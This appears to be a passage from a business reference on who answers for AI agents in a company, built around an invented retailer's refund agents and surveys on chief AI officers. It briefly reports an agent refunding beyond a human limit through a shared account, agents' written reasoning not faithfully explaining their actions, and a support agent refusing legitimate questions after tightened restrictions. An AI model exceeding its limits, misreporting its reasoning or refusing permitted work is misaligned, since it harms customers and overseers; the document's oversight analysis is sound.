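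The returns manager needs access to the customer's message, the reason code, the payment and the supplier claim, which are held in three departments. Alexander Feick, a vice-president at eSentire, told ITPro that a company should be able to reconstruct who or what started a piece of work, what evidence the agent used, what it changed and which checks it passed. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, explain that this matters more for agents than for staff because a manager can ask an employee to explain an action, but an agent's action may result from a chain of documents, reasoning steps and tools that is hard to piece together afterwards. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. If the log gives "customer reports damage" as the reason, the returns manager still has to read what the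 customer wrote.

If the retailer makes 400 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 13 hours. The accountable person could check 30 in an hour. If 20 of the day's 400 refunds carry a wrong code, a random sample of 30 has about a four in five chance of including at least one. If only one refund is wrong, the chance is 7.5%. An hour of checking a day would therefore reveal a common fault quickly but a rare one slowly, and the retailer has to decide whether that is acceptable. McKinsey imagines a single manager with a small team orchestrating hundreds of agents. Such a manager might answer for all of them in principle, but she couldn't spend an hour a day checking each workflow.

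Finally, she needs the power to restrict what the agents do as well as to stop them. If her only option is to halt all refunds in December, she will hesitate, probably for too long. She should also be able, for example, to lower the limit for damage refunds from £250 to £50, or have the agent prepare refunds for a clerk to approve. She should not be able to raise the £250 limit, because finance set it.

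The lower limit also has to apply to the agent. Telang and colleagues describe a customer service representative who can refund up to $500 and an agent that does the same job through a shared system account. The limit may not cover that account, so the agent could refund $5,000 in a single step. Iqbal's company sells a platform for agents, but anyone can test whether the limit applies by lowering it and asking the agent for a larger refund.

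### Mapping the refund workflow

An accountability map lists the steps of a workflow, the person who answers for each step, and what that person can do about it. It's easiest to start from the harm, here the false claim against the manufacturer, and work back to the customer's message. A map that stopped at the payment, where customer service considers the case closed, would leave out the false claim, which is the most expensive part.

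Each of the three agents then gets its own accountable person. A team leader in customer service answers for whether reason codes match what customers wrote. A payments manager in finance answers for whether each refund goes to the right customer, once, for the right amount. A purchasing manager answers for supplier claims and changes to orders. Each of them can stop their own agent and require the engineer, who used to be the only person able to change its instructions, to make the changes they ask for.

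Responsibility for the handover between customer service and purchasing is harder to assign. Once the false claims come to light, the purchasing manager can argue that he was entitled to rely on the code, and the team leader can reply that he should have checked before billing anyone. Both have a point, because a code can be good enough for customer service but not for purchasing. Customer service may be happy to treat a doubtful case as damaged, since £180 might be a reasonable price for keeping a customer, but purchasing needs evidence that would satisfy a manufacturer.

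The returns manager should be accountable for the handover, since she is accountable for the result. She might require the customer service agent to pass on the customer's own words, and forbid the purchasing agent to file a claim unless those words describe a fault or come with a photograph. The team leader is then responsible for making sure the evidence is passed on, and the purchasing manager for making sure no claim is filed without it. The returns manager is responsible if the rule is bad.

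Next, suppose the supplier of the customer service agent replaces the model behind it. The retailer hasn't changed the instructions, but the new model interprets complaints more generously, and the share of refunds coded as damage rises from 6% to 9%. Telang and colleagues warn that a system that passes its tests may behave differently after a model update. IMDA says such updates should trigger a review and suggests that they may need a full one, while small changes to an agent's instructions can have a lighter one. That's a sensible default, but the retailer shouldn't apply it mechanically, because a small change such as adding "treat damaged packaging as damage" to the instructions could cost more in refunds than a new model.

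At PwC Singapore, the developers watch for model changes and manage them so that users don't have to. The retailer could do the same, with the returns manager deciding whether a new model may handle refunds. Its contract should require the supplier to give notice of a new model and, if possible, to keep the old one running for a while. The engineer then runs both models on a few hundred past messages, and the manager reviews the cases where they disagree before deciding. If the supplier won't promise notice, the engineer can run the same messages every night and tell the manager when the answers change.

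Suppose the returns manager resigns. Her name stays on the register of agents, and warnings go to a mailbox that nobody opens. The agents keep running, so everything looks normal until someone needs her. A promotion, a long illness or a reorganisation can have the same effect.

The map should name a deputy with the same powers as the lead, and the personnel department shouldn't close a departing employee's file until someone has accepted that person's agents. A new lead should accept responsibility for the agents in writing, after seeing the open problems and using the stop control once. deVadoss would also name a "retirement owner" for each agent, which helps when a project ends and its team moves on.

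People forget such procedures, so it helps if an agent's authorisation also expires. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, has its human resources director issue a fresh authorisation to its payroll agent before each monthly run, stating which records the agent may use and the most it may pay. If the director left and nobody took over, the agent would have no authority for the next month. IMDA also recommends denying agents permission by default when the people who approve their actions are unreachable. For refunds, restricting the agents would be better than stopping them. If nobody renews the authorisation, they could still prepare refunds for clerks to approve, which would be slow and irritating enough for someone to notice the vacancy.

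| Step or event | Who answers | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reason code | Customer service team leader | Order new instructions, require a photograph, stop the agent |
| Paying the refund | Payments manager in finance | Lower the limit or daily total, hold payments, stop the agent |
| Filing the claim and changing the order | Purchasing manager | Hold claims, limit changes to orders, stop the agent |
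| Handovers and the overall result | Returns manager | Set what evidence must accompany a code, hold any refund or claim, bring back human approval |
| New model from the supplier | Returns manager, using the engineer's tests | Refuse the new model for refunds or narrow what it may do |
| Returns manager leaves or is away | Her deputy; if there is none, the chief operating officer | Everything the returns manager can do, until a successor accepts |

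The real map would have names and telephone numbers where this one has job titles.

### One owner for the workflow, or one for each agent

Four people now answer for one refund, which may seem like too many. A company could instead name only the returns manager or only the three agent owners.

Naming an owner for each agent is practical because agents are clearly separated. Each has its own login, instructions and tests, and its owner can know all of them. deVadoss's contract for an agent names an accountable owner, and he thinks companies should split work between agents only for durable reasons, such as separate business ownership. If the retailer followed that advice, each agent would belong to one department and its owner would be obvious.

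However, the owners can each do their job properly and still produce a bad result. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Both may be working as their owners intend. Telang and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which a company's lawyers insisted that its support agent never mention a certain competitor, even though the company's own help articles often did. Engineers tightened the agent's restrictions, which gave the lawyers what they wanted but made the agent refuse to answer legitimate questions. Someone responsible for the whole workflow would have had to decide how many unanswered questions to accept in exchange for the ban.

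A single workflow owner can make that kind of decision, but she has trouble when workflows share an agent. The purchasing agent also restocks shelves, so if the returns manager rewrote its instructions to suit refunds, the owner of the restocking workflow might change them back the next day. The returns manager also can't know three departments' rules as well as the people who work with them.

On balance, a workflow that crosses departments needs an owner for each agent and an owner for the whole workflow, who answers for the result. The purchasing manager decides how his agent works for everyone, while the returns manager decides what the refund workflow may use it for, so she can hold every refund claim without stopping orders for stock. If they disagree about a change, the more cautious setting stays in place until the chief operating officer decides. Naming both kinds of owner is worthwhile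 only where agents from several departments depend on each other. An agent that works alone, such as one that sorts job applications for a single team, needs only one owner, and many of the retailer's 200 agents may be like that.

### The moral crumple zone

A serious objection to naming an accountable person is that it may just choose the scapegoat in advance. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

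One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made serious mistakes and received much of the early blame, but the panel had misled them.

The retailer could easily build something similar. Suppose the false claims embarrass it, so it stops paying refunds automatically and has a clerk approve all 400 a day. For a damage refund, her screen shows the order, the price and the words "damaged on arrival". Like the light, those words show what the system concluded rather than the state of the machine. She approves nearly everything because nothing on the screen gives her a reason to refuse. When the manufacturer complains again, the log shows her name beside each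 refund.

Checks on human oversight can make the clerk's position worse. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. These measurements are useful for judging how the review is set up, but if the retailer uses them to judge the clerk, it will send her on a training course and leave the screen and the 400 cases as they are.

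The map can protect her if the retailer names only people who have what a lead needs. The clerk has no access to the messages, no time to read them and no power to change the agent, so she can't answer for the reason codes. She can answer for following the approval procedure, and whoever designed that procedure answers for whether it works. If the returns manager asks to pause damage refunds in the second week of December and the chief operating officer refuses, the map should record the request and the refusal, and he answers for the refunds made after that. But if she had the records, the time and the power, and ignored a week of warnings, it is fair to blame her, even under Elish's argument.

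Companies can also shift blame onto customers. IMDA suggests that a company tell users what they are responsible for, such as double-checking everything an agent tells them. That may be reasonable for an employee with access to the company's policies, but a customer often has no way to check. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a man who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from an Air Canada chatbot. As Telang and colleagues recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was effectively a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected the argument and held the company responsible. The ruling made Air Canada answerable to the customer, but the company still had to work out which of its own people should have kept the chatbot's information correct.

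## Who holds authority over AI now, according to surveys

Named leads can answer for the refund agents, but some executive or function also needs authority over all 200 agents. Consultancies, research firms and software companies surveyed thousands of executives in 2025 and 2026 about who makes decisions on AI, and the answers seem to conflict. Most chief executives say they make them. Most technology chiefs say they answer for systems they don't fully control, and few chief AI officers (CAIOs) say they control the money. Nearly all these surveys cover AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of who controls agents.

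### How many companies have a CAIO

IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders between February and April 2026, and announced in May that 76% of their organisations had a chief AI officer (CAIO), up from 26% a year earlier. That would be unusually fast growth for any executive post, so the source of the 26% figure is worth checking.

The 26% figure came from a different kind of survey. For *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), IBM's research arm, the Institute for Business Value, wanted to question chief AI officers (CAIOs) themselves. It contacted more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025, and 26% said they had one. That is about 600 organisations, close to the 624 people who took the survey, so the 26% looks like the success rate of a search for CAIOs. IBM also chose the sample deliberately to cover particular regions and kinds of business, and it accepted people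 who led AI for a single business unit or region. IBM's 2023 figure of 11% came from a magazine article. The three figures therefore don't form a proper series.

It's also unclear what counts as a CAIO. IBM lists Nike among the companies that have one, although the person it names is Global Head of Data and AI. IBM itself has no CAIO. When its in-house writer asked Joanne Wright, the senior vice-president for transformation and operations, whether she was one in practice, she replied "Yes and no", an answer her chief executive couldn't give on a yes-or-no questionnaire.

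A smaller survey gives a much lower figure for 2026. In Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), 48% of 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy said their company had a CAIO. The 28-point gap is too large to be due to chance with samples of this size, but it may reflect a different mix of industries. In Verdantix's survey the share was 83% in finance and 73% in business services, so a sample with more banks would produce a higher total. The post has almost certainly become more common since 2025, but it's unclear whether half or three-quarters of large companies now have one.

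### Who says they decide

BCG (2026) found that 72% of chief executives call themselves the main decision-maker on AI, which BCG says is double the share a year earlier. It concludes that chief executives are taking over from chief information officers (CIOs) as leaders of AI. But the 72% is based only on chief executives' answers about their own "level of involvement" in decisions. Half of them also believed their jobs depended on getting AI right, which gives them good reason to take charge of it, but perhaps also to exaggerate their role.

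Verdantix asked more narrowly who makes the final decision on major AI investments. The chief executive decides at 40% of organisations, the CIO or head of IT at 23%, and the CAIO at only 4%. Since 48% of the companies have a CAIO, the CAIO decides at roughly one in twelve of the companies that have one. The 40% and BCG's 72% can both be right, because a chief executive can lead on AI in general and still leave a large software purchase to the CIO.

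CAIOs themselves report only slightly more power. In a study published in November, IBM (2026) found that 18% of them had full control over AI investment decisions. The year before, 61% had told the IBM Institute for Business Value that they controlled their organisation's AI budget. The questions differed, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that CAIOs lost power. A CAIO can control a budget after others have agreed its size, but still lack full control over investment decisions if the finance chief has to sign them off. The later survey also included heads of AI and other equivalents, who may be less senior.

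*Futurum Survey Finds Organizations with a Chief AI Officer Are Nearly 3x* (2026), from the technology research firm Futurum Group, reports separately on the most advanced organisations and the rest. Combining the two groups gives a third estimate, that the CAIO is the main decision-maker on AI in about 14% of the organisations surveyed. The estimates of 4%, 14% and 18% are fairly far apart, but all suggest that most CAIOs share the important decisions with someone more powerful.

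IBM (2026) announced in June that two-thirds of technology chiefs are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control, and 70% said teams across the business deploy technology faster than IT can track it. The full report, the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), words the first finding more broadly, as accountability "for outcomes in systems they don't fully control". That description could also apply to rented payroll software twenty years ago. The 70% figure is better evidence of a problem with agents, because technology chiefs can't restrict agents they don't know about.

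Pearl Meyer, an executive pay and leadership consultancy, surveyed board members and corporate leaders. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* that 90% of board members said responsibility for leading AI belongs with the C-suite (the most senior executives) and the people who report to them. Among corporate leaders, 32% said the C-suite as a group was accountable for AI strategy, 22% chose the level below it, 27% chose individual business leaders and 17% chose the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

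Board members and executives disagree less than it appears, because the board members' answer combines the C-suite and its direct reports, while the executives' answers separate them. The executives' first two groups add up to 54%. Many heads of finance or legal also sit in the C-suite or report to it, so including them could bring the total to 71%. The survey had only 108 respondents, so each group is small. About seven in ten of their companies were still piloting AI or using it ad hoc, and some may not have needed to settle the question yet.

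Even so, 45% of board members put clear ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in readiness for AI, compared with only 22% of C-suite executives. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer told Gerut that executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them are involved with it. That may describe how AI works in a company, but it would not help a manufacturer find out who at the retailer can withdraw a false claim.

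The *Wharton 2025 AI Adoption Report* found that no individual role was accountable for AI in a third of enterprises, according to ITPro. ITPro presents this as support for Asana's finding that a third of office workers didn't know whom to contact about a problem. The figures match by coincidence, since one counts companies and the other counts workers. A company where no individual is accountable may have given the job to a committee, and an employee at a company with a chief AI officer may not know who that is.

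| Survey | Who answered | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 640 chief executives, out of 2,360 executives | Published January 2026 | Their own involvement in AI decisions | 72% call themselves the main decision-maker |
| Verdantix | 306 leaders responsible for AI strategy | August 2026 | Final decision on major AI investments | Chief executive 40%, CIO or head of IT 23%, CAIO 4% |
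| IBM | 1,667 CAIOs and equivalents | April to June 2026 | Their own control of AI investment | 18% have full control |
| Futurum Group | 820 people who make decisions about AI | Published March 2026 | Main decision-maker on AI | CAIO in about 14% |
| IBM | 2,000 senior technology executives | January to April 2026 | Their own accountability and control | Two-thirds answer for systems they don't fully control |
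| Pearl Meyer, reported by Gerut | 108 board members and executives | February and March 2026 | Responsibility for leading AI | 90% of board members name the C-suite and its reports; executives split four ways |
| Wharton, reported by ITPro | Enterprises; ITPro gives no number | 2025 | Whether one role is accountable for AI | A third have none |

### Why the answers conflict

Most of these surveys ask people about their own jobs, and people know their own part in a decision better than anyone else's. Executives at the same company can therefore give different answers that are all true. Suppose the invented retailer has a CAIO. Its chief executive decided that agents should handle refunds, so he tells BCG that he is the main decision-maker. The CIO is responsible for the systems the agents log in to but can't stop customer service from changing its rules, so she tells IBM that she lacks full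 control. The CAIO proposed the project, but the finance chief cut its budget by a third, so the CAIO tells IBM that he doesn't fully control investment.

They also mean different things by "owning AI", which can be setting strategy, controlling the budget or overseeing what the systems do. A company can centralise one of these while decentralising another. Verdantix finds that companies are gathering AI budgets in central technology departments, while 79% of executives in IBM's study of chief executives say they are decentralising decisions. At the retailer, IT could easily pay for every agent while finance and customer service decided how to use them.

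These surveys cover oversight least, though it matters most to a command centre. In IBM's November study, 73% of AI leaders said they had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but only 61% said that decision rights over AI were clearly defined and consistently applied. At least 12% therefore reported the first but not the second. Such a company might require a person to approve every refund above £250 but never settle whether that person works in finance or customer service.

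The 61% may be too high, since many of the AI leaders surveyed presumably helped write the rules and may find them clearer than others do. In a separate IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 1,000 C-suite executives, seven in ten reported unclear decision rights, fuzzy accountability and governance that can't keep up. That figure combines three complaints, so it doesn't show how many executives found decision rights unclear.

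None of the results above shows who may pause an agent against the wishes of the department that uses it, which is the core of central authority. IBM's November study comes closest. It includes a question about whether AI leaders can quickly pause or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. A respondent could answer yes because the software has a stop button, even if they could be fired for using it.

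A company can get a better answer about itself in an afternoon by asking its own executives. The retailer could ask its chief executive, CIO, finance chief and head of customer service separately who can stop the refund agent on a Saturday and who can overrule that person. If they give four different names, the retailer has found a problem that surveys of other companies would not have revealed.

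### Whether a CAIO improves results

Futurum found that a CAIO was the main decision-maker on AI in 29.4% of the 109 organisations at the top stage of AI maturity, compared with 11.5% of the other 711, a ratio of 2.6. These figures imply that about 28% of organisations where a CAIO led on AI had reached the top stage, against 11% of the rest. Futurum's headline claim is broader: that organisations with a CAIO are nearly three times more likely to reach the top stage. But "the rest" includes companies with a CAIO who isn't the main decision-maker, and these probably outnumber the companies where the CAIO leads on AI.

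Futurum's survey would produce the same numbers if CAIOs had no effect on maturity and companies with a great deal of AI were more likely to put one in charge because they have more to coordinate. There is some reason to think that having more AI does lead companies to appoint a CAIO. The IBM Institute for Business Value writes that a CAIO is less critical while a company is running pilots and becomes important when it wants to turn them into larger programmes. Schneider Electric, for example, had AI projects before it had a CAIO. If companies generally follow that order, maturity is at least part of the reason they appoint one.

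Futurum says its result holds across company size and sector, which makes it less likely that the correlation arises only because large companies or banks tend to have both a CAIO and more mature AI. But an enthusiastic chief executive with plenty of money might appoint a CAIO and also fund the projects that make the company mature. Futurum also doesn't explain in its announcement how it assigned organisations to maturity stages. If the scale gives credit for clear leadership, part of the correlation comes from the scoring method.

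IBM's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* states that organisations with a chief AI officer (CAIO) get a 10% greater return on their AI spending. Its account of the method describes a survey of 624 CAIOs and equivalents but no group of companies without one, so it's unclear what IBM compared these organisations with. The return figures are also doubtful, because 68% of the CAIOs said they start AI projects even when they can't measure the effects, which would make a 10% difference hard to detect reliably.

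In 2026 IBM put the advantage at 5%. The first companies to create the post may already have been unusually good at AI, in which case the gap would shrink as ordinary companies followed. The two surveys may also have measured returns differently. In its article on the newer figure, IBM attributes better results to how companies organise and govern AI rather than to the title.

In the 2025 report, CAIOs with a centralised or hub-and-spoke structure reported 36% higher returns than those with a decentralised one. But about 40% of companies with a pilot in a single function were decentralised, compared with 10% of those that had scaled AI across the business. A pilot often costs money for a year before it earns any, so decentralised companies could show lower returns simply because more of them have just started. A fairer test would compare centralised and decentralised companies at the same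 stage.

The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), a study of chief executives, does not isolate the effect of appointing a CAIO. Companies that redesigned their senior team around AI had scaled 10% more AI initiatives across the business, and appointing a CAIO "with real authority" is one characteristic of that group. Their leaders had also redesigned workflows, given operations chiefs and heads of business lines more power to change how work is done, and created new AI jobs at every level. Any of these changes could explain the extra 10%, and so could a general enthusiasm for AI that led a company to make them all.

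IBM's November study surveyed only chief AI officers (CAIOs), so it can't compare their companies with those that lack an AI leader. It compares "high-impact" CAIOs with the others. The high-impact group reports that 63% of its AI projects deliver measurable results, against 43% for the rest, and that it takes eight months to extend a successful project across the company instead of 13.5. IBM describes this group as CAIOs whose organisations report stronger results. If IBM chose them for those results, the differences are to be expected.

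The high-impact group is nearly four times as likely as the others to say it can quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems. In this group, 96% say they stop or cut failing projects even when a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46% of the others. Also, 96% say that AI outputs can trigger actions without a person, compared with 40% of the others, and 95% say they reinvest the gains from AI. Because the group agrees almost unanimously with several favourable statements, some of its members may simply rate everything about their company highly. The announcement doesn't explain how IBM selected the group, so these practices may also have been part of the definition.

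Copying the group's habits on this evidence would be a mistake, especially letting agents act alone. That autonomy may be a result of the companies' success rather than a cause. They might have loosened the controls only after years of good records, or they might have been lucky so far.

In IBM's study of technology chiefs, companies with controls built into their AI systems, such as limits on what an agent can access, reported 25% fewer incidents than those that rely on manual governance, yet deployed 16 times as many agents. If both figures describe the same groups, the companies with built-in controls have about one-twentieth as many incidents per agent. That difference is hard to believe, and it is more likely that the two groups count differently, since a company with a good register knows about all its agents, while one without a register reports only those that somebody remembers.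 The companies with built-in controls also had 18% higher operating margins, so they may have had more to spend on other ways to prevent mistakes.

CAIOs may still be useful. Someone with a view of the whole company could well have prevented the false supplier claims, and these surveys are too crude to detect that kind of benefit. A convincing study would follow the same companies for several years and record when each gave somebody central authority and which powers that person received. It would then compare their wrong payments and stoppages with those of similar companies that made no such change, using ledgers and incident logs instead of executives' estimates. The retailer could try a small version by choosing half its workflows at random, putting them under central authority six months before the others, and counting the wrong payments in each half. The two halves wouldn't be fully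 independent because some workflows share agents, but the retailer would learn more about its own case than it would from a survey of 2,000 chief executives.

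## Choosing who holds central authority

The retailer has to rely mainly on argument to decide whom to put in charge, because surveys of other companies can't settle the question. Its executives may not agree on who is in charge now. Only 34% of C-suite executives in a mid-2026 Pearl Meyer survey said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*.

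Writers disagree about who should hold central authority. Wernicke's *Why Only the CEO Can Make AI Work at Scale* (2026) and Constellation Research's *To Succeed in AI, Let The CEO Take Over* (2026) argue for the chief executive. An opinion article on the South African technology site ITWeb argues for a CAIO, but would accept a CIO whose job had been properly rewritten. IBM gives much of the role to its head of transformation and operations. Li, in *Stop Arguing About Who Owns AI*, wants one executive to own the outcome, whatever that person's title. Stuart (2026), in *Who in the C-Suite Should Own AI?*, thinks companies should divide up the decisions instead of looking for an owner.

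### Stuart's proposal to divide the decisions

Stuart describes a large insurance company whose chief executive asked his senior team to decide who owned AI, a story Andrews retells in *Who Owns AI?*. The CIO said that AI was technology infrastructure, the COO said that agents operated inside workflows, and the CFO said that AI was already making underwriting decisions that affected profit. The heads of risk, personnel and data had equally reasonable claims. The executives did not reach a decision at the meeting, and the company later advertised for a CAIO.

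Whoever sets an agent's permissions and budget controls a growing share of the company's decisions, so every executive has a reason to want the job. Arguments over who should control earlier software were narrower.

Stuart would have the company list its decisions about AI and assign each to a named executive. In Andrews's version of this map, the operating chief or the head of a business line decides what an agent is for and how to measure its success. The CIO decides how engineers build and connect it, and the data chief sets the rules for data access. The risk chief and the general counsel set risk thresholds and the escalation procedure, the personnel chief works out how people and agents share accountability, and the finance chief judges the investment. A CAIO may keep the map up to date and bring the executives together when a new use of AI doesn't fit it. Andrews doesn't always separate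 Stuart's recommendations from his own. He also runs an executive search firm, so he has an interest in companies hiring the kind of CAIO he describes.

One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company, divides authority over its agents between business units and a central team. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, reports that the company had more than fifty agents in early 2026. Business units define what each agent is for, the central team owns the data, architecture and delivery, and no agent goes live without a named business owner. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the finance chief, while a finance manager who sat with the AI team developed it and looked after it day to day. MIT CISR says this reduced coordination work and sped up progress. The evidence comes from one company, which approved the material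 about itself, but it suggests that divided authority can work with dozens of agents.

Smith (2026) reaches a similar view in *Who should own AI?*, based on a survey of 2,891 European leaders. Accountability for complex decisions about people is already spread across levels and functions, and Smith argues that governing AI depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights. Smith also warns that spreading responsibility without deliberate design creates risk.

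The map could leave no executive with the authority to stop a harmful agent. In Andrews's example, the CIO may shut agents down if they interfere with the stability of the company's systems, but the retailer's false damage refunds don't interfere with any system. If the risk chief's threshold is a loss of £50,000 and the refunds have so far cost £9,000, the agents could go on paying them while every executive follows the map.

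The map therefore needs one entry for who may pause any agent for any reason, and another for whose rule applies when two rules conflict. Whoever is named in both entries has most of what this reference calls central authority. Stuart's proposal is good and makes the central job smaller, but companies still need to give that job to someone.

Li's reply to Stuart's article takes a similar view. She agrees that every executive should own a piece of AI, and compares the person in charge to a conductor, who plays no instrument but is the only one listening to the whole orchestra. But she wants this person to focus on getting value from AI, and leaves the controls to the risk chief. Someone with that job would be well placed to lead the retailer's AI programme, but shouldn't be the one deciding whether to halt part of it in December.

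### The chief executive and the CAIO

Wernicke argues that the chief executive should hold central authority because AI changes who decides what, so some executives lose authority, and "a peer cannot strip authority from a peer". If a chief AI officer asks the chief operating officer to hand decisions over to a system, the company will probably carry on as before. It's hard to imagine anyone below Moderna's chief executive ordering the change he made in May 2025, when he merged human resources and IT under a former personnel chief. He reasoned that a company with thousands of agents and 5,800 employees can't design its workforce and its systems separately.

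Wernicke acknowledges that chief executives have very little spare time. He replies that their job is to decide who makes the decisions and settle the disputes that follow, not to evaluate models, and that the most committed already spend more than eight hours a week on AI. This is a fair reply, but it means his argument supports a chief executive who gives central authority to someone else and hears the appeals. Eight hours a week is enough to appoint that person and back them up, but not to judge on a Saturday whether 40 refunds an hour look wrong.

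He also overstates how hard it is for one executive to overrule another. Finance chiefs routinely refuse other executives' spending, and those executives accept it because the chief executive has given finance chiefs standing authority to do so. The chief executive could give a CAIO or risk chief similar authority to pause agents.

A chief executive may also be too hopeful about AI to pause it. BCG found 62% of chief executives confident that AI would pay off, compared with 48% of non-technical executives outside the C-suite. One of BCG's explanations is that chief executives overlook some of what it takes to embed AI in a company.

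A CAIO has the time that a chief executive lacks, and has no department to defend. At the retailer, a CAIO could follow a refund through customer service, finance and purchasing without caring which of them looked bad. But the title brings no power. IBM's *CAIOとCEOの連携*, an article in Japanese on how CAIOs and chief executives work together, points out that a finance chief controls finance, but a CAIO has no built-in ownership of a company's agents. Without a way to enforce decisions, CAIOs often have to rely on persuasion. One IBM consultant says they often describe themselves as alone on an island.

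Tim Crawford, an adviser to CIOs whom IBM interviewed, sees a precedent in the chief digital officers whom companies rushed to appoint about a decade ago, often from outside. Some struggled because they didn't know the business well enough, and the work often fell back on the CIO. Crawford thinks many AI leaders do better as senior vice-presidents who coordinate than as rivals to the finance or operating chief. In *Don't Rush to Appoint a Chief AI Officer*, written for the research firm Gartner, McCartney (2024) likewise thought a head of AI below the C-suite would be enough for most companies. That may still be right for coordinating projects, but it is less convincing for stopping agents, since a senior vice-president would find it even harder than a CAIO to halt an agent the operating chief wanted to keep.

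CAIOs also tend to have conflicting duties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on AI in US government agencies describes the agencies' CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates", who have to promote lower-risk AI and mitigate the dangers of higher-impact AI. These duties are usually compatible, but when a popular agent starts making doubtful decisions, the CAIO has to choose which duty comes first. A company that wants its CAIO to hold central authority should at least avoid tying that person's bonus to the number of agents launched.

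### Technology, operations and risk chiefs

The best argument for giving the CIO central authority is that she can act immediately, because her engineers control the agents' logins and some of them probably work at weekends already. The same argument applies to the CTO in a company that builds its own agents. At the software company SAP, one person is both CTO and CAIO.

However, a CIO can usually tell whether an agent is running but not whether its work is correct, and she can't stop agents she doesn't know about. Most technology chiefs told IBM that teams deploy technology faster than IT can track it. ITWeb also notes that CIOs are already responsible for cybersecurity, service delivery and replacing old systems, and warns that AI added "by assumption, not mandate, gets managed at the margins". It recommends writing the new duties into the job, including setting AI strategy, redesigning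 work, governing model risk and providing assurance to the board. This clarifies the CIO's mandate but adds to her workload.

The operating chief can argue for central authority because the agents' daily work is operations. He knows what a normal day of refunds looks like and what harm stopping them would do. IBM's equivalent, Joanne Wright, says she is accountable for how the company uses AI to change the way it works, while each leader remains accountable for adopting it in their own team. But Wright describes her role as removing friction, and pausing agents adds it. The retailer's operating chief also loses more from a pause than anyone else, because he has to deal with the angry customers if refunds stop in the second week of December.

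The risk chief gains nothing when an agent launches, and she is used to thinking about small losses that repeat thousands of times. The usual objection, which has some merit, is that she would slow everything down. She gets little thanks for approving an agent that works, but people remember the one that failed, so she has some reason to say no too often. In IBM's November study, 75% of AI leaders said governance, risk or compliance delays action driven by AI. However, their own projects are the ones that have to wait, and the figure doesn't separate pointless delays from those that prevented a loss. The risk chief also knows little about everyday operational problems, such as dented boxes.

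The remaining executives have narrower claims.

| Executive | Best claim | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Finance chief | Agents commit the company's money, and finance can already refuse spending | The false reason code cost nothing at the moment the agent chose it |
| Personnel chief | Agents do work that staff used to do, so the company should plan for both together | Personnel staff can't switch an agent off; Moderna's combined chief also runs IT |
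| Data chief | No agent works without access to data | The refund agents were entitled to all the data they used |
| Security chief | Can have any agent's login revoked within minutes | Security staff look for intruders, and the false refund came from an authorised agent |

### A procedure for choosing

Before choosing who holds central authority, the retailer should define the job by listing its decisions about agents. A consultant's podcast, The Digital Transformation Playbook, offers a usable starting list: who chooses the platform and suppliers, who approves uses of AI, who decides that a workflow is ready, who owns the business case and who can stop a deployment. The retailer should add who may overrule a stop and who may keep an agent running with a known fault.

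Next, the company identifies the decisions that need one answer for every department because different answers could cause harm. One NZ's leaders, for example, decided that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, and that rule fails if even one department's agents ignore it. At the retailer, these decisions include what every agent must record, which actions no agent may take, and who can pause any agent. The people who handle returns can still decide whether a dented box counts as damage. If only five or six decisions need a single answer, the executives may have less to disagree about than they thought.

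The retailer then excludes anyone who can't stop an agent outside their own department. It can test this by asking each candidate to have a harmless agent in another department paused at a quiet time. The finance chief can hold a payment but can't stop the customer service agent from choosing codes, so he is excluded. The personnel and data chiefs also fail, as would a new CAIO unless the chief executive granted the power first. The security chief can revoke logins, but she reports to the CIO, so the retailer counts that power as the CIO's. The chief executive would pass, but he is making the appointment and has to stay free to hear appeals against whoever he appoints.

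That leaves the operating chief, the CIO and the risk chief. The retailer compares them on five criteria:

- stopping power, or how quickly and widely the candidate's order to pause takes effect;
- independence from deployment targets, meaning that neither the candidate's bonus nor their reputation depends on keeping agents running;
- knowledge of the work the agents do;
- technical reach, or direct command of the logins, records and engineers;
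- time.

### Scoring the retailer's candidates

The invented scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The operating chief gets 5 for stopping power because the retailer's emergency plan lets him halt any process, including payments. The CIO and the risk chief each get 3. The CIO can cut off any agent, but by custom she asks the department first. The risk chief can order a halt to any agent, but IT has to carry it out, which can take hours on a busy day. The operating chief and the CIO score poorly on independence because his bonus depends partly on the savings from agents, and hers partly on the number of agents in use.

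| Criterion | Operating chief | CIO | Risk chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping power | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Independence from deployment targets | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Knowledge of the work | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Technical reach | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Time | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| **Total with independence doubled** | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| **Total with knowledge of the work doubled** | 21 | 20 | 18 |

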